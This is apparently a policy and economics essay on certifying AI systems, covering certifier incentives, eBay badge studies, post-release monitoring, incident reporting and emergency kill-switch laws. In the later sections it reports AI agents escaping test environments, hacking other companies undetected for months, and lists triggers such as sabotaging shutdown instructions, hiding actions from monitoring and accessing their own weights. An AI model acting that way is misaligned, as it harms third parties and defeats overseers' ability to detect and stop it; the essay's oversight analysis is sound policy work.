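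Firms that sell in several countries would benefit most from mutual recognition, in which each authority accepts assessments made under the others' rules. As an illustration, a start-up that needs a $300,000 assessment in each of three jurisdictions pays $900,000. If the second and third authorities accept the first report and charge $30,000 each to check local requirements, it pays $360,000. The saving matters far more to the start-up than to the large developer. Faveri and colleagues likewise expect more consistent rules to make it easier for new firms to enter a market.

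SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to try to avoid duplicate obligations, for instance by accepting reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. In the text on GovBuddy, this applies only where practicable, and the earlier work must also satisfy California's own requirements. The clause covers only the section of the law on designating IVOs, so it might spare an auditor from proving its competence twice. It does not require Illinois or the EU to accept a Californian report, and it does not save developers an audit, since SB 813 does not require them to have one.

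BSA would rather have California build on international standards and accreditation than run its own scheme. That would make recognition easier, because an authority abroad could check a certifier against rules it already knows. But mutual recognition gives firms a reason to look for the most lenient certifier in any participating country. If one country approves certifiers that skip the difficult tests, the others have to accept their reports or stop recognising them. An agreement would need shared minimum tests and a right to repeat some of them, and each country would have to spend part of the savings on those checks.

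## Judging what a certificate does for reputation and market access

A start-up that spends $300,000 on a certificate can earn the money back in two ways. Customers may choose its product over a rival's, or pay more for it, because they take the certificate as a sign of quality. The start-up may also gain access to a market where a law, a public tender, an insurer or an online platform requires a certificate.

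Customers learn nothing from a certificate that every product can get. But if sellers legally need the certificate to sell their product, it is worth as much to them as one that is hard to get, and it takes less effort to obtain.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain why good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In a version of the model with illustrative dollar amounts, cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should be sold.

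But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same happens at every lower price, until nobody trades. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

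Markets for AI systems rarely collapse so completely, because buyers can try a product first and vendors have reputations to protect. But a trial helps only with faults that show up quickly. A phone company can soon tell whether its refund agent is polite, but it would struggle to tell whether the agent reveals a customer's address once in 10,000 conversations.

### How much a certificate should raise confidence

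A certificate helps buyers identify safer products only if unsafe ones usually fail the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of 1,000 AI systems are safe and that 95 per cent of the safe ones pass. Suppose also that a strict certifier passes 10 per cent of the unsafe systems, while a lax one passes 80 per cent.

| | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 665 | 665 |
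| Unsafe systems that pass | 30 | 240 |
| All certified systems | 695 | 905 |
| Chance that a certified system is safe | about 96% | about 73% |

Bayes' rule gives the last row for any share *f* of unsafe systems that pass:

P(safe, given a certificate) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × *f*)

A buyer who starts 70 per cent confident that a system is safe gains 26 percentage points from the strict certificate and about 3 from the lax one, although both certifiers treat safe systems identically. The buyer therefore needs to know *f*, which a certifier could estimate by testing systems with planted faults.

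The calculation also assumes that every developer applies for certification. If all the unsafe developers apply to the lax certifier but only half of the safe ones do, about 58 per cent of certified systems are safe. A buyer would then be more likely to get a safe system by choosing at random from all systems than by choosing a certified one.

When sellers decide whether to seek certification, buyers may also infer that a seller without a certificate is hiding low quality (Stahl and Strausz 2017). In the strict certifier's case, only 35 of the 305 systems that fail are safe. But if only a fifth of developers apply, whether their systems are safe or not, about 66 per cent of the uncertified systems are safe, so buyers have little reason to hold a missing certificate against a developer. A voluntary scheme may therefore have to grow before firms feel any pressure to join it.

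### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier may know much more about a product than it tells buyers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

For example, three developers might sell products worth $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000 to buyers. Buyers assume that any uncertified product is the weakest one, so they pay only $100,000 for it. The certifier charges every developer the same fee. If it publishes the exact quality of each product it certifies, the weakest developer gains nothing from a certificate and doesn't buy one. The certifier can sell certificates to the other two for $100,000 each. If it charged more, it would lose the middle developer and earn no more in total.

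If the certifier instead sets a standard that all three products meet, buyers pay the average value, $200,000, for any certified product. A certificate is then worth $100,000 to each developer, so the certifier sells three at that price and earns $300,000, which leaves the best developer with no more money than the worst.

Many real labels are similarly uninformative. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two US energy labels for appliances. Energy Star, which is voluntary, shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use. EnergyGuide, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. Certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential.

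Rules on fees can make certificates less informative. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, which removes one reason to inflate it. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) finds that a profit-maximising certifier that must charge a flat fee issues vaguer certificates, because they must appeal to both weak and strong sellers. In the paper's model the vagueness does no economic harm, but the model assumes certifiers are honest and quality is fixed. California could keep its ban and also require IVOs to publish their test results.

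AI developers decide how much to spend on safety, so the quality of their systems isn't fixed. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that certificates must then reveal something to encourage sellers to invest in quality. Even so, *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* concludes that a monopoly certifier would give buyers imprecise information. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which is an argument for approving several.

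### The price of honesty

But competition has a drawback if certifiers can take bribes. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asked when a certifier that cares only about money would stay honest. In his model, buyers learn a product's true quality by using it and stop trusting a certifier as soon as they catch it lying.

Suppose one new seller arrives each year with a product equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 million. Testing costs nothing and a certificate costs $250,000 (illustrative figures that fit the model). Only sellers whose products are worth at least $500,000 buy a certificate. The others sell uncertified for $250,000, the average value of their products. On average, the certifier therefore sells one certificate every two years and earns $125,000 a year.

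A seller with a worthless product could sell it for $1 million with a false certificate, so it would pay a bribe of up to $750,000. The certifier refuses if its future honest profits are worth more to it than the bribe:

bribe ≤ yearly profit × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Here *δ* is what a dollar next year is worth to the certifier today. If *δ* is 0.9, its future profits are worth $1.125 million and it refuses the bribe. But if two certifiers share the market equally, each has only $562,500 to lose and takes it. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly, because a certifier with the whole market has the most to lose.

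A certifier may also need to charge a high fee to stay honest. If *δ* is 0.855, it takes the bribe at its most profitable fee, $250,000, but refuses it at $293,000. The higher fee leaves more good products uncertified, so uncertified products sell for more and a cheat has less to gain.

This complicates Hadfield and Clark's case for competing private regulators, because competition may push certifiers to disclose more while giving each of them less reason to be honest. It also complicates conflict-of-interest rules. Strausz warns that the US law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal could have made auditors easier to corrupt, because it reduced the future income they would lose by cheating.

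His assumption about detection is the weakest part of the model when it is applied to AI. If buyers discover a false certificate only half the time, the monopolist's expected loss falls from $1.125 million to $562,500, and it takes the bribe too. Detection could be much less likely still when harms are rare or delayed. Reputation alone is therefore a poor way to keep certifiers of frontier models honest, which strengthens the case for state rechecks.

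### Seller badges on eBay

Some of the best evidence on how buyers respond to certification comes from eBay, which awards a "Top Rated Seller" badge to reliable sellers. Simply comparing the sales of sellers with and without the badge would be misleading, because those with it are probably better in other ways. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) instead compares cases where the same seller offered the same item at the same price with and without the badge. It uses 1.6 million such comparisons from nearly 23,000 sellers on eBay's UK site, and accounts for the better search position that a badge can bring.

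The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7 per cent. Buyers were willing to pay about 7 per cent more, or 89 pence on an item at the median price of £14. The effect was 45 per cent larger for sellers with short track records than for those with long ones, and about 50 per cent larger in categories where badges were rare than where they were common.

An unknown start-up might therefore gain proportionally more from a certificate than a famous developer, but it would still struggle to recover the $300,000 cost. If a certificate raised the start-up's sales by 7 per cent, or $140,000 a year, the start-up would earn another $28,000 a year at an illustrative profit margin of 20 per cent. The same percentage increase would earn the large developer another $28 million. To break even, the start-up would need $1.5 million in new sales, which would be more likely to come from a market it could not otherwise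 enter.

Making a badge harder to get also changes who enters a market. When eBay replaced an older, easier badge in 2009, the share of sellers with a badge fell much more in some product categories than in others. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) compared 400 of these categories. A 10 per cent larger drop in the share of badged sellers led to about 3 per cent more entrants, although this effect faded after six months. The average quality of entrants rose and stayed higher, but there were more entrants at both the top and the bottom of the quality range. Good sellers had more to gain from a rarer badge, and poor sellers were harder to distinguish from the better ones who had just lost theirs.

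Sellers who lost the badge had to accept lower prices relative to other sellers. Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and regained it within three months clearly improved their service. A stricter standard for AI might similarly have the most influence on developers who just miss it.

eBay later based the badge less on customer reviews and more on records such as delivery times. Sifat and Alam (2026), in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, summarise a study of the change by Hui, Jin and Liu. Sellers improved on the new measures but aimed to stay just above the cut-off. The badge influenced buyers more in categories where the new measures matched their own experience. In some markets, sales shifted to larger sellers, because eBay judged the seller's whole record and not each listing. The researchers suggest certifying individual listings to help small sellers. By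 the same reasoning, a start-up with one excellent product may gain more from a certificate for that product than from one for its whole organisation.

A guarantee can partly replace a badge. *Reputation and Regulations* examines a programme in which eBay protected buyers against bad purchases. The badge then added less to a seller's price, but the protection raised total welfare by an estimated 2.9 per cent, partly because more low-quality sellers left. A phone company might likewise prefer a start-up that promises to reimburse it for mistaken refunds over one that only shows it a certificate. Repayment cannot undo some harms, however, such as the release of a customer's address.

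### Restaurant grades and other markets

Certificates can affect safety as well as sales. According to Elfenbein and colleagues, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles introduced hygiene report cards for restaurants, customers moved towards cleaner restaurants and foodborne illness became less common. The fall in illness is the more important finding, but it is less certain because food poisoning also varies with outbreaks unrelated to restaurant grades.

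Ho (2012) later described inflated and inconsistent restaurant grades in several US cities, which could defeat the purpose of grading. If nearly every restaurant gets an A, customers learn as little from the grades as they would from the lax AI certifier.

Elfenbein and colleagues review other studies that give further reasons for caution. Certification had little effect on demand for childcare where providers already supplied other information about quality. Hospitals in New York may have turned away severely ill patients to protect their scores on public report cards. An AI vendor could similarly refuse customers whose difficult cases would worsen its results.

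### When uncertified products cannot enter

A certificate required for market entry has value even if no customer looks at it. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will need the CE mark once the postponed duties begin. The mark will do little to distinguish one product from another, because every lawful competitor will have it too. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, it will rest on the provider's own assessment, so buyers will be mistaken if they treat it as an outside opinion.

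Public buyers can create demand without a new product law by putting a requirement in their tenders. Faveri and colleagues call this the "power of the purse", and report that most of the AI bills in US states were about government's own use of AI and that many added procurement requirements. However, a tender might ask only for documents that the vendor writes itself, rather than a certificate.

Insurers have a direct financial reason to care about quality. Akerlof noted that when the price of health insurance rises, healthy people tend to drop out first, which leaves the insurer with sicker customers. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a safe system causes $10,000 of claims a year on average and an unsafe one $100,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge about $37,000 to break even, and the safe developers may go without cover. With the strict certificate from the earlier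 example, the insurer could charge certified systems about $14,000, compared with about $34,000 with the lax one.

An insurer that covered many AI systems could check its claims records to learn which certificates predicted fewer losses, and stop giving discounts for the rest. That would put pressure on lenient certifiers. But a new type of system has few past claims to check. Even the strict certificate's saving of $23,000 a year would also cover only a small part of its $300,000 cost.

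Online platforms could be another source of demand for certification, because AI agents increasingly act through users' accounts. A shopping agent might log in to a customer's account, compare prices and place an order. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares three ways to decide whether the platform must let the agent in. If the platform decides, it can shut out an agent after the developer has spent money adapting to the site, so developers invest too little. If the user decides, the developer may neglect risks to the platform or to other people.

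Zhang and Xu's third option is to give certified agents a protected right of access. An agent would have to meet requirements such as proof of the user's permission, a way to revoke that permission, auditable records and limits on how often the agent contacts the site. The platform could still block agents that failed, but could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated. This arrangement can waste less value than either alternative in their simulations, which use assumed figures and do not estimate the effects on any real platform. Much would also depend on who wrote the requirements, because a platform with its own shopping agent could set conditions that its competitors cannot meet.

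### What is known about demand for AI certificates

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (April 2024) described AI certification as almost ready but short of demand. After two years of work, its working group found that certifiers and developers would invest only if they expected enough customers. It urged governments and private firms with large purchasing budgets to create that demand. Illinois's audit requirement should create some of it from 2028, but only among the largest developers.

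Investors seem interested in responsible AI but poorly equipped to judge it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. An independent certificate could fill that gap, but the sample is small, and agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit an investor to acting on it.

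Papakonstantinou and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust might make people value an outside opinion, or it might extend to certifiers that the companies pay.

These surveys did not compare purchases with and without an AI certificate, so they cannot show that a certificate increases sales. A list of successful firms with certificates could not show this either, since successful firms can more easily afford them. The eBay studies provide causal evidence, but a hospital choosing diagnostic software has more at stake than someone making a £14 purchase from a stranger, and it may employ experts who look beyond the label. An online marketplace for business software could test the effect directly by showing a product's certificate to a random half of visitors and comparing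 sales at the same price.

### Whether buyers care enough

Buyers of AI systems may need only a simple label when they choose, provided that someone with more time, such as an insurer or a regulator, checks what is behind it. On eBay, fewer than 1 per cent of buyers looked at the detailed seller ratings, according to Sifat and Alam, but many of the same buyers responded to the badge that eBay displayed in the search results. Their response is some evidence against the objection that buyers will ignore an AI system's certificate and choose the cheapest or most capable system.

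A clearer label will not help much if the buyer isn't the person who gets hurt. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool may never notice the qualified applicants the tool rejects, and those applicants have no say in the purchase. Even an employer that understood a certificate might choose a cheaper tool without one. New York City's bias-audit law binds employers whether or not they care about the result, but it does not make them choose the fairest tool. Applicants therefore also depend on what the city does when an audit finds bias.

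## Checking a certified system after release

If an auditor tests a hiring tool for bias in January and the vendor replaces the model in February, the audit's findings apply only to the January version, which nobody uses any more.

Frontier models change several times a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, 84 days later. Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and up to five for AI in regulated products. A developer that released a model every 84 days would release about 17 successors in four years, so the expiry date matters less than the rules on which changes end a certificate early.

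A certificate can also become outdated without any change to the model. The start-up might give its refund agent a new tool that changes delivery addresses, so that a caller could trick the agent into sending him someone else's new phone. The phone company might let shop staff use the agent, although the certifier tested it only with customers. Or someone might find a phrase that makes the agent reveal addresses, and post the phrase online. In that last case the product is unchanged and the certificate is still accurate, but a buyer can no longer rely on the certificate.

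### Which changes need a new assessment

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The duty applies even if only the current customer uses the modified system.

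Who decides whether a change meets that definition depends on who assessed the system. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the existing certificate. If the provider assessed the system itself, it also decides whether its own changes meet the definition.

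California gives developers more freedom. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but does not define the term. A large developer describes in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to count, and could choose a threshold so high that it rarely has to report.

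The EU also lets providers plan some changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. Such a plan might let the start-up retrain the refund agent every month on recent conversations. Each new version would have to pay no more than 0.5 per cent of 10,000 false claims, have no new tools and keep the $200 refund limit. If a version failed, the start-up would go back to the previous one.

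Such a plan has to be narrow, because a plan to "improve the agent's performance" would allow almost anything. It should also hold every version to the same fixed limit, not just compare it with the previous version. Suppose the rate of wrong refunds starts at 0.3 per cent and each monthly retraining raises it by 0.04 percentage points. A test of 10,000 conversations cannot reliably detect a single increase of that size, but after ten months the rate would be 0.7 per cent.

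### Three changes to the refund agent

The hypothetical certificate for the refund agent covers version 2.3 and ends early if the start-up changes the model, the tools or the refund limit. It does not mention the prompt, which contains the start-up's written instructions to the model.

Suppose callers complain that the agent is cold, and the start-up adds a sentence to its prompt telling it to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The start-up keeps the version number because it has not changed any code. The certifier repeats 1,000 of the false-claim conversations and finds 12 wrong refunds, when it expected about 3. The true rate is now probably between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent, above the limit of 0.5 per cent. At five cents a conversation, the test costs $50. The certificate should have required the start-up to report changes to the prompt, although most changes would need only a short test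 like this one.

Changes to safeguards are harder to judge, because the certifier tested the agent and its safeguards together. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that contains another customer's address, and the start-up wants to loosen it because it sometimes stops people from correcting their own address. No caller obtained another customer's address in the certifier's 3,000 test conversations, but the filter blocked 45 replies that contained one, according to its log. Without the filter, the agent would have failed in 1.5 per cent of the conversations, so the certifier needs to repeat the whole test with the looser filter. If the filter had blocked no replies, the old result would still be good evidence about ordinary callers, and the certifier could concentrate on deliberate attacks.

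Replacing the underlying model makes nearly all the test results obsolete. The new model may be better on average but more easily fooled by a caller who claims to have a supervisor's approval. The certifier would have to repeat all 13,000 conversations, for $650, and the 80 hours of attacks, for $12,000 at an illustrative $150 an hour. It could reuse its scripts and much of what it learned from records and interviews, so the second certificate should cost far less than the first.

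The start-up can ask for a new test only if it knows that the model has changed. Its contract with the large developer should require notice of every update and let the start-up keep using the old version until the certifier has tested the new one.

### Reporting incidents

Some faults become known only when they cause harm. The table compares current EU and California duties to report such incidents with California's November 2026 proposal. CalMatters reports that the proposal would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

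| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
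| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to the weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's November proposal (not yet law) | A wider range of incidents, including loss of control that hurts nobody | 48 hours for most reports |

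*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois.

The definition of a reportable incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody, the incident may therefore not qualify. CalMatters reports that supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason. The November proposal would make any loss of control reportable, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by Wiblin that supports the proposal. The state would then receive many more reports and need enough staff to pick out the urgent ones.

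A shorter deadline also does nothing about incidents that developers fail to notice, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day of discovery. The Governor of California wrote in his September order that AI agents had in some instances worked undetected for months to hack other companies. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours saves 13 days, which is little compared with months. A shorter deadline is still worth having if an agent is attacking someone at the time, and it need not be a great burden, because EU providers may send an incomplete report first and Californian developers may amend theirs later.

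A developer that hurries to repair a fault may destroy the evidence of what caused it. The EU requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, but the provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the refund agent were a high-risk system, the start-up could switch it off at once but should keep a copy of the faulty version.

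Certifiers do not automatically receive these reports. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. A certifier could therefore leave a certificate in place for months after an incident that would have changed its decision. To prevent this, it can require the certificate holder to notify it promptly of incidents as a condition of certification.

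### Suspending, restricting or withdrawing a certificate

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must set a deadline for the provider to correct the problem. If the provider does not correct it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. The measure must be proportionate, and the notified body must give its reasons.

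The refund agent's certifier could follow the same rules after the change to the prompt. It might give the start-up ten days to delete the new sentence and pass the test again. If the start-up needed longer, the certifier could restrict the certificate to an agent that answers questions but cannot pay refunds, or suspend the certificate until a new version passed. Withdrawing the certificate would make sense if the start-up could not repair the fault or had hidden the change.

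The provider must be able to appeal, but Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the certificate stays suspended in the meantime. Keeping it suspended is safer for the public, but a slow appeal can then ruin a start-up that turns out to be right. A firm with $2 million in yearly revenue that could sell nothing without its certificate would lose about $490,000 during a 90-day appeal, compared with about $77,000 during a two-week appeal.

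Buyers may not hear about a suspension. A notified body has to inform the other notified bodies and its supervising authority, which makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system quietly to another certifier. The EU will also have a public database of high-risk systems, in which providers enter the certificate's number and expiry date. But the required entries adopted in 2024 do not include whether the certificate is suspended. A hospital could look up a system, see an expiry date in 2030 and assume the certificate is still valid. Certifiers could solve this cheaply by publishing a list of the certificates they have suspended.

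### When the certifier loses its status

A certificate can also be at risk because of something the certifier did. The EU's rules depend on how the notified body stopped working.

A notified body that closes voluntarily must give at least a year's notice if the closure is planned. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months after it closes if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. The new body must fully assess the systems within those nine months.

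If the authority suspends or restricts the notified body's designation, the body has ten days to tell its clients. Their certificates stay valid if, within a month, the authority confirms that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for resolving the problem. They also stay valid if the authority confirms that the body will issue no relevant certificates during the suspension and states whether the body can still monitor the existing ones. If the body cannot, each client has three months to confirm that another notified body has temporarily taken over.

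If a notified body's designation is completely withdrawn, the nine-month period mentioned earlier applies. The replacement body has twelve months to complete its assessment, and the national authority can extend the certificates three months at a time until then. These rules don't cover certificates that the notified body should never have issued. The authority must have those suspended or withdrawn.

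These arrangements work only if other certifiers have room for more clients. Suppose a notified body with 40 certificates loses its designation, and only two others remain, each able to take on 10 more systems. Half the systems would lose their certificates, including some with nothing wrong with them. An authority that foresees this may hesitate to act against a bad certifier, so it is safer to have several certifiers before one fails.

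### Visits, daily tests and certifiers on site

Notified bodies must carry out periodic audits of a provider's quality management system. They may visit the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and run further tests on those systems. The Act does not specify how often audits must take place. A certifier that audits once a year will, on average, find a new fault six months after it appears.

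Daily automatic tests can find some faults much sooner. Suppose the certifier's software holds 300 false-claim conversations with the refund agent every day, for $15, and raises an alarm if 4 or more end in a wrong refund. At the usual failure rate of 0.3 per cent, the test would raise about five false alarms a year. If an update raised the rate to 3 per cent, the first day's test would have a 98 per cent chance of detecting it. If the rate only doubled to 0.6 per cent, the chance would be about 11 per cent a day, so detection would take nine days on average.

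These tests cannot find a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as the system starting to pay anyone who claims to be recently bereaved. For high-risk systems, the EU requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data from customers. Complaints and reversed payments might reveal the fault, but the provider would decide how thoroughly to look for it.

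California is considering closer supervision of frontier developers. Newsom's order asked for advice on having every large frontier developer host a designated verification organisation, which would work on site and audit it periodically. Under the November recommendations, state regulators would receive the evaluators' unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Wiblin adds that developers would have to prove compliance, and that a court could stop any that failed to do so from developing its models further.

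The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for having certifiers work on site. The agents broke out of test environments, where a certifier that examines only released products would not have seen them. An evaluator inside the company can also learn that staff plan to relax a safeguard, and can test the change before it reaches customers.

However, evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for a year may come to share the staff's view of what is normal, or hope for a job there. Sending unredacted findings to the state stops the developer from censoring them, but the evaluator could still leave something out. Rotating the evaluators and having a second team repeat some of their work would help, but both take more people. Six METR researchers now have employee-like access at Anthropic. Giving each of the six companies in the White House accord a team of that size would take 36 people, and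 Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.

The plan may also come late. A law that California passes next year in the usual way would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. A developer that released a model on 1 September 2026 and another every 84 days would have released five more by then. Legislators could make the law take effect immediately with a two-thirds majority. In a special session they would need only a simple majority, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended.

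Certifiers cannot station people in thousands of start-ups, so small firms will have to rely on automatic tests and on reporting their own changes. A certifier stationed at a large developer could also help them, because it would know about a model update before release and could warn the certifiers of products built on the model, if its confidentiality agreement allowed that.

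## Writing an emergency suspension power

Because most AI certificates are voluntary, stopping a system usually takes a legal order. A government without a law for this purpose may use one written for another purpose. The US Department of Commerce, for example, used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A government can also sue. In November, according to CalMatters, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, but such a lawsuit is a slow way to prevent further attacks.

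The EU already has powers to take AI systems off the market. The United States has only proposals:

- California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement two years earlier, according to CalMatters.
- The AI Kill Switch Act is a federal bill from a Democrat, Ted Lieu, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. It would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).
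- Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a ballot measure that joined yearly certification to emergency orders. California still had no power of this kind in November, according to UA.News, so the measure had not taken effect.

A hypothetical case helps to compare these texts. Thousands of businesses run AI agents on a large developer's model, and some of the agents start breaking into banks' computers. The developer blames a few customers and offers to block their accounts. Officials suspect a fault in the model itself.

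### Who may give the order

The EU divides this power between national authorities and the Commission. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can evaluate a system it suspects of presenting a risk and require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 81 provides a procedure for settling disputes when one country objects to another's measure. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

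In the bank case, the Commission would be responsible for the large developer's model, and a national authority would be responsible for the agent that another firm had built on it. Officials could lose time deciding who is in charge, because nobody would yet know whether the model or the agent was at fault.

The federal bill gives the decision to one person, the secretary of homeland security. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Oldham's measure would have given the decision to a seven-member commission. Four offices would have chosen the members, who would have served six-year terms and could have been removed only for cause.

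One official can decide within an hour. A commission takes longer to assemble but would be harder for a governor to pressure. A law could use both by letting one official suspend a system for three days and requiring a commission to confirm any longer suspension.

An authority's territory also limits what its order can achieve. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that supplies the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But an order to stop supplying a model in Europe would not stop an agent running on that model in Brazil from attacking a European bank. An order from California might reach further, because many of the companies that would have to carry it out are based there.

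Congress could also weaken a state's power without mentioning shutdowns. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A state that cannot demand incident reports may not learn that it needs to order a suspension. According to a November summary from one of the bill's sponsors, the bill would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

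### What triggers an order, and how much proof it takes

The table compares the main triggers. Its entry for Oldham's measure uses the interim definition of catastrophic harm, which would have applied until the commission wrote its own.

| Proposal | Harm | Behaviour of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Unintended conduct that has caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Sabotaging a shutdown instruction; hiding actions from monitoring; gaining unauthorised access to its own weights |
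| Oldham's measure | Actual or imminent: 10 deaths, 100 people in hospital, loss of essential services to more than 100,000 Californians for over a day, or compromised state elections | Imminent loss of human control; active circumvention of required safety controls |
| California's report | An imminent threat of catastrophic harm | A serious risk of loss of human control |

A trigger based on past harm is easy to check, but officials must wait for the harm to occur before they can act. If the attacks on banks cost $500 million a day (an illustrative figure), losses would pass the federal bill's $100 million threshold within five hours. With a trigger of $1 billion, the figure in California's current definition of catastrophic risk, officials would have to wait two days.

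Officials can act on a system's behaviour before anyone is hurt, but only if the law describes that behaviour precisely. An investigator can often establish from logs whether a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction. The federal bill also lists pursuing a goal the developer never intended, which is much vaguer. That description might cover a chatbot that flatters users to keep them talking, which few people would call an emergency.

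An emergency power should not depend on a breach of the rules either. Article 82 of the AI Act lets a national authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. In the bank case, the developer may have kept every promise and passed every test, because nobody thought to test for this kind of attack. Article 83 covers formal faults such as a missing CE mark, which would rarely justify an emergency order. The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so authorities have had little chance to enforce them.

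The law must also specify how sure officials have to be. Oldham's measure required "substantial evidence" of a clear and present danger. In US law this usually means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if someone else might conclude otherwise. California's report would require "compelling evidence", according to UA.News's summary of another agency's story, so the original wording may differ.

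The choice between "substantial" and "compelling" evidence could decide the bank case. Suppose logs show that agents belonging to 12 unrelated customers broke into banks in the same way. That is probably substantial evidence of a fault in the model, but a sceptical judge might not find it compelling until someone had reproduced the fault, which could take a week.

### Which systems the power covers

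The federal bill has two size tests, according to Broadband Breakfast. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the law counted each model separately, the second test could leave out the newest ones, because a model released in September 2026 would have no revenue from 2025. A developer that replaced its models every few months might never have one old enough to qualify. To cover these models, the law would need to count revenue from the whole model family.

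The bill might also not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when they introduced the bill. But the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

EU law has a similar gap. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. California's recommendations would cover more of a company's internal work. The Governor wants independent checks during training and a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap could prevent some emergencies, but it would be a standing limit on research and needs its own justification.

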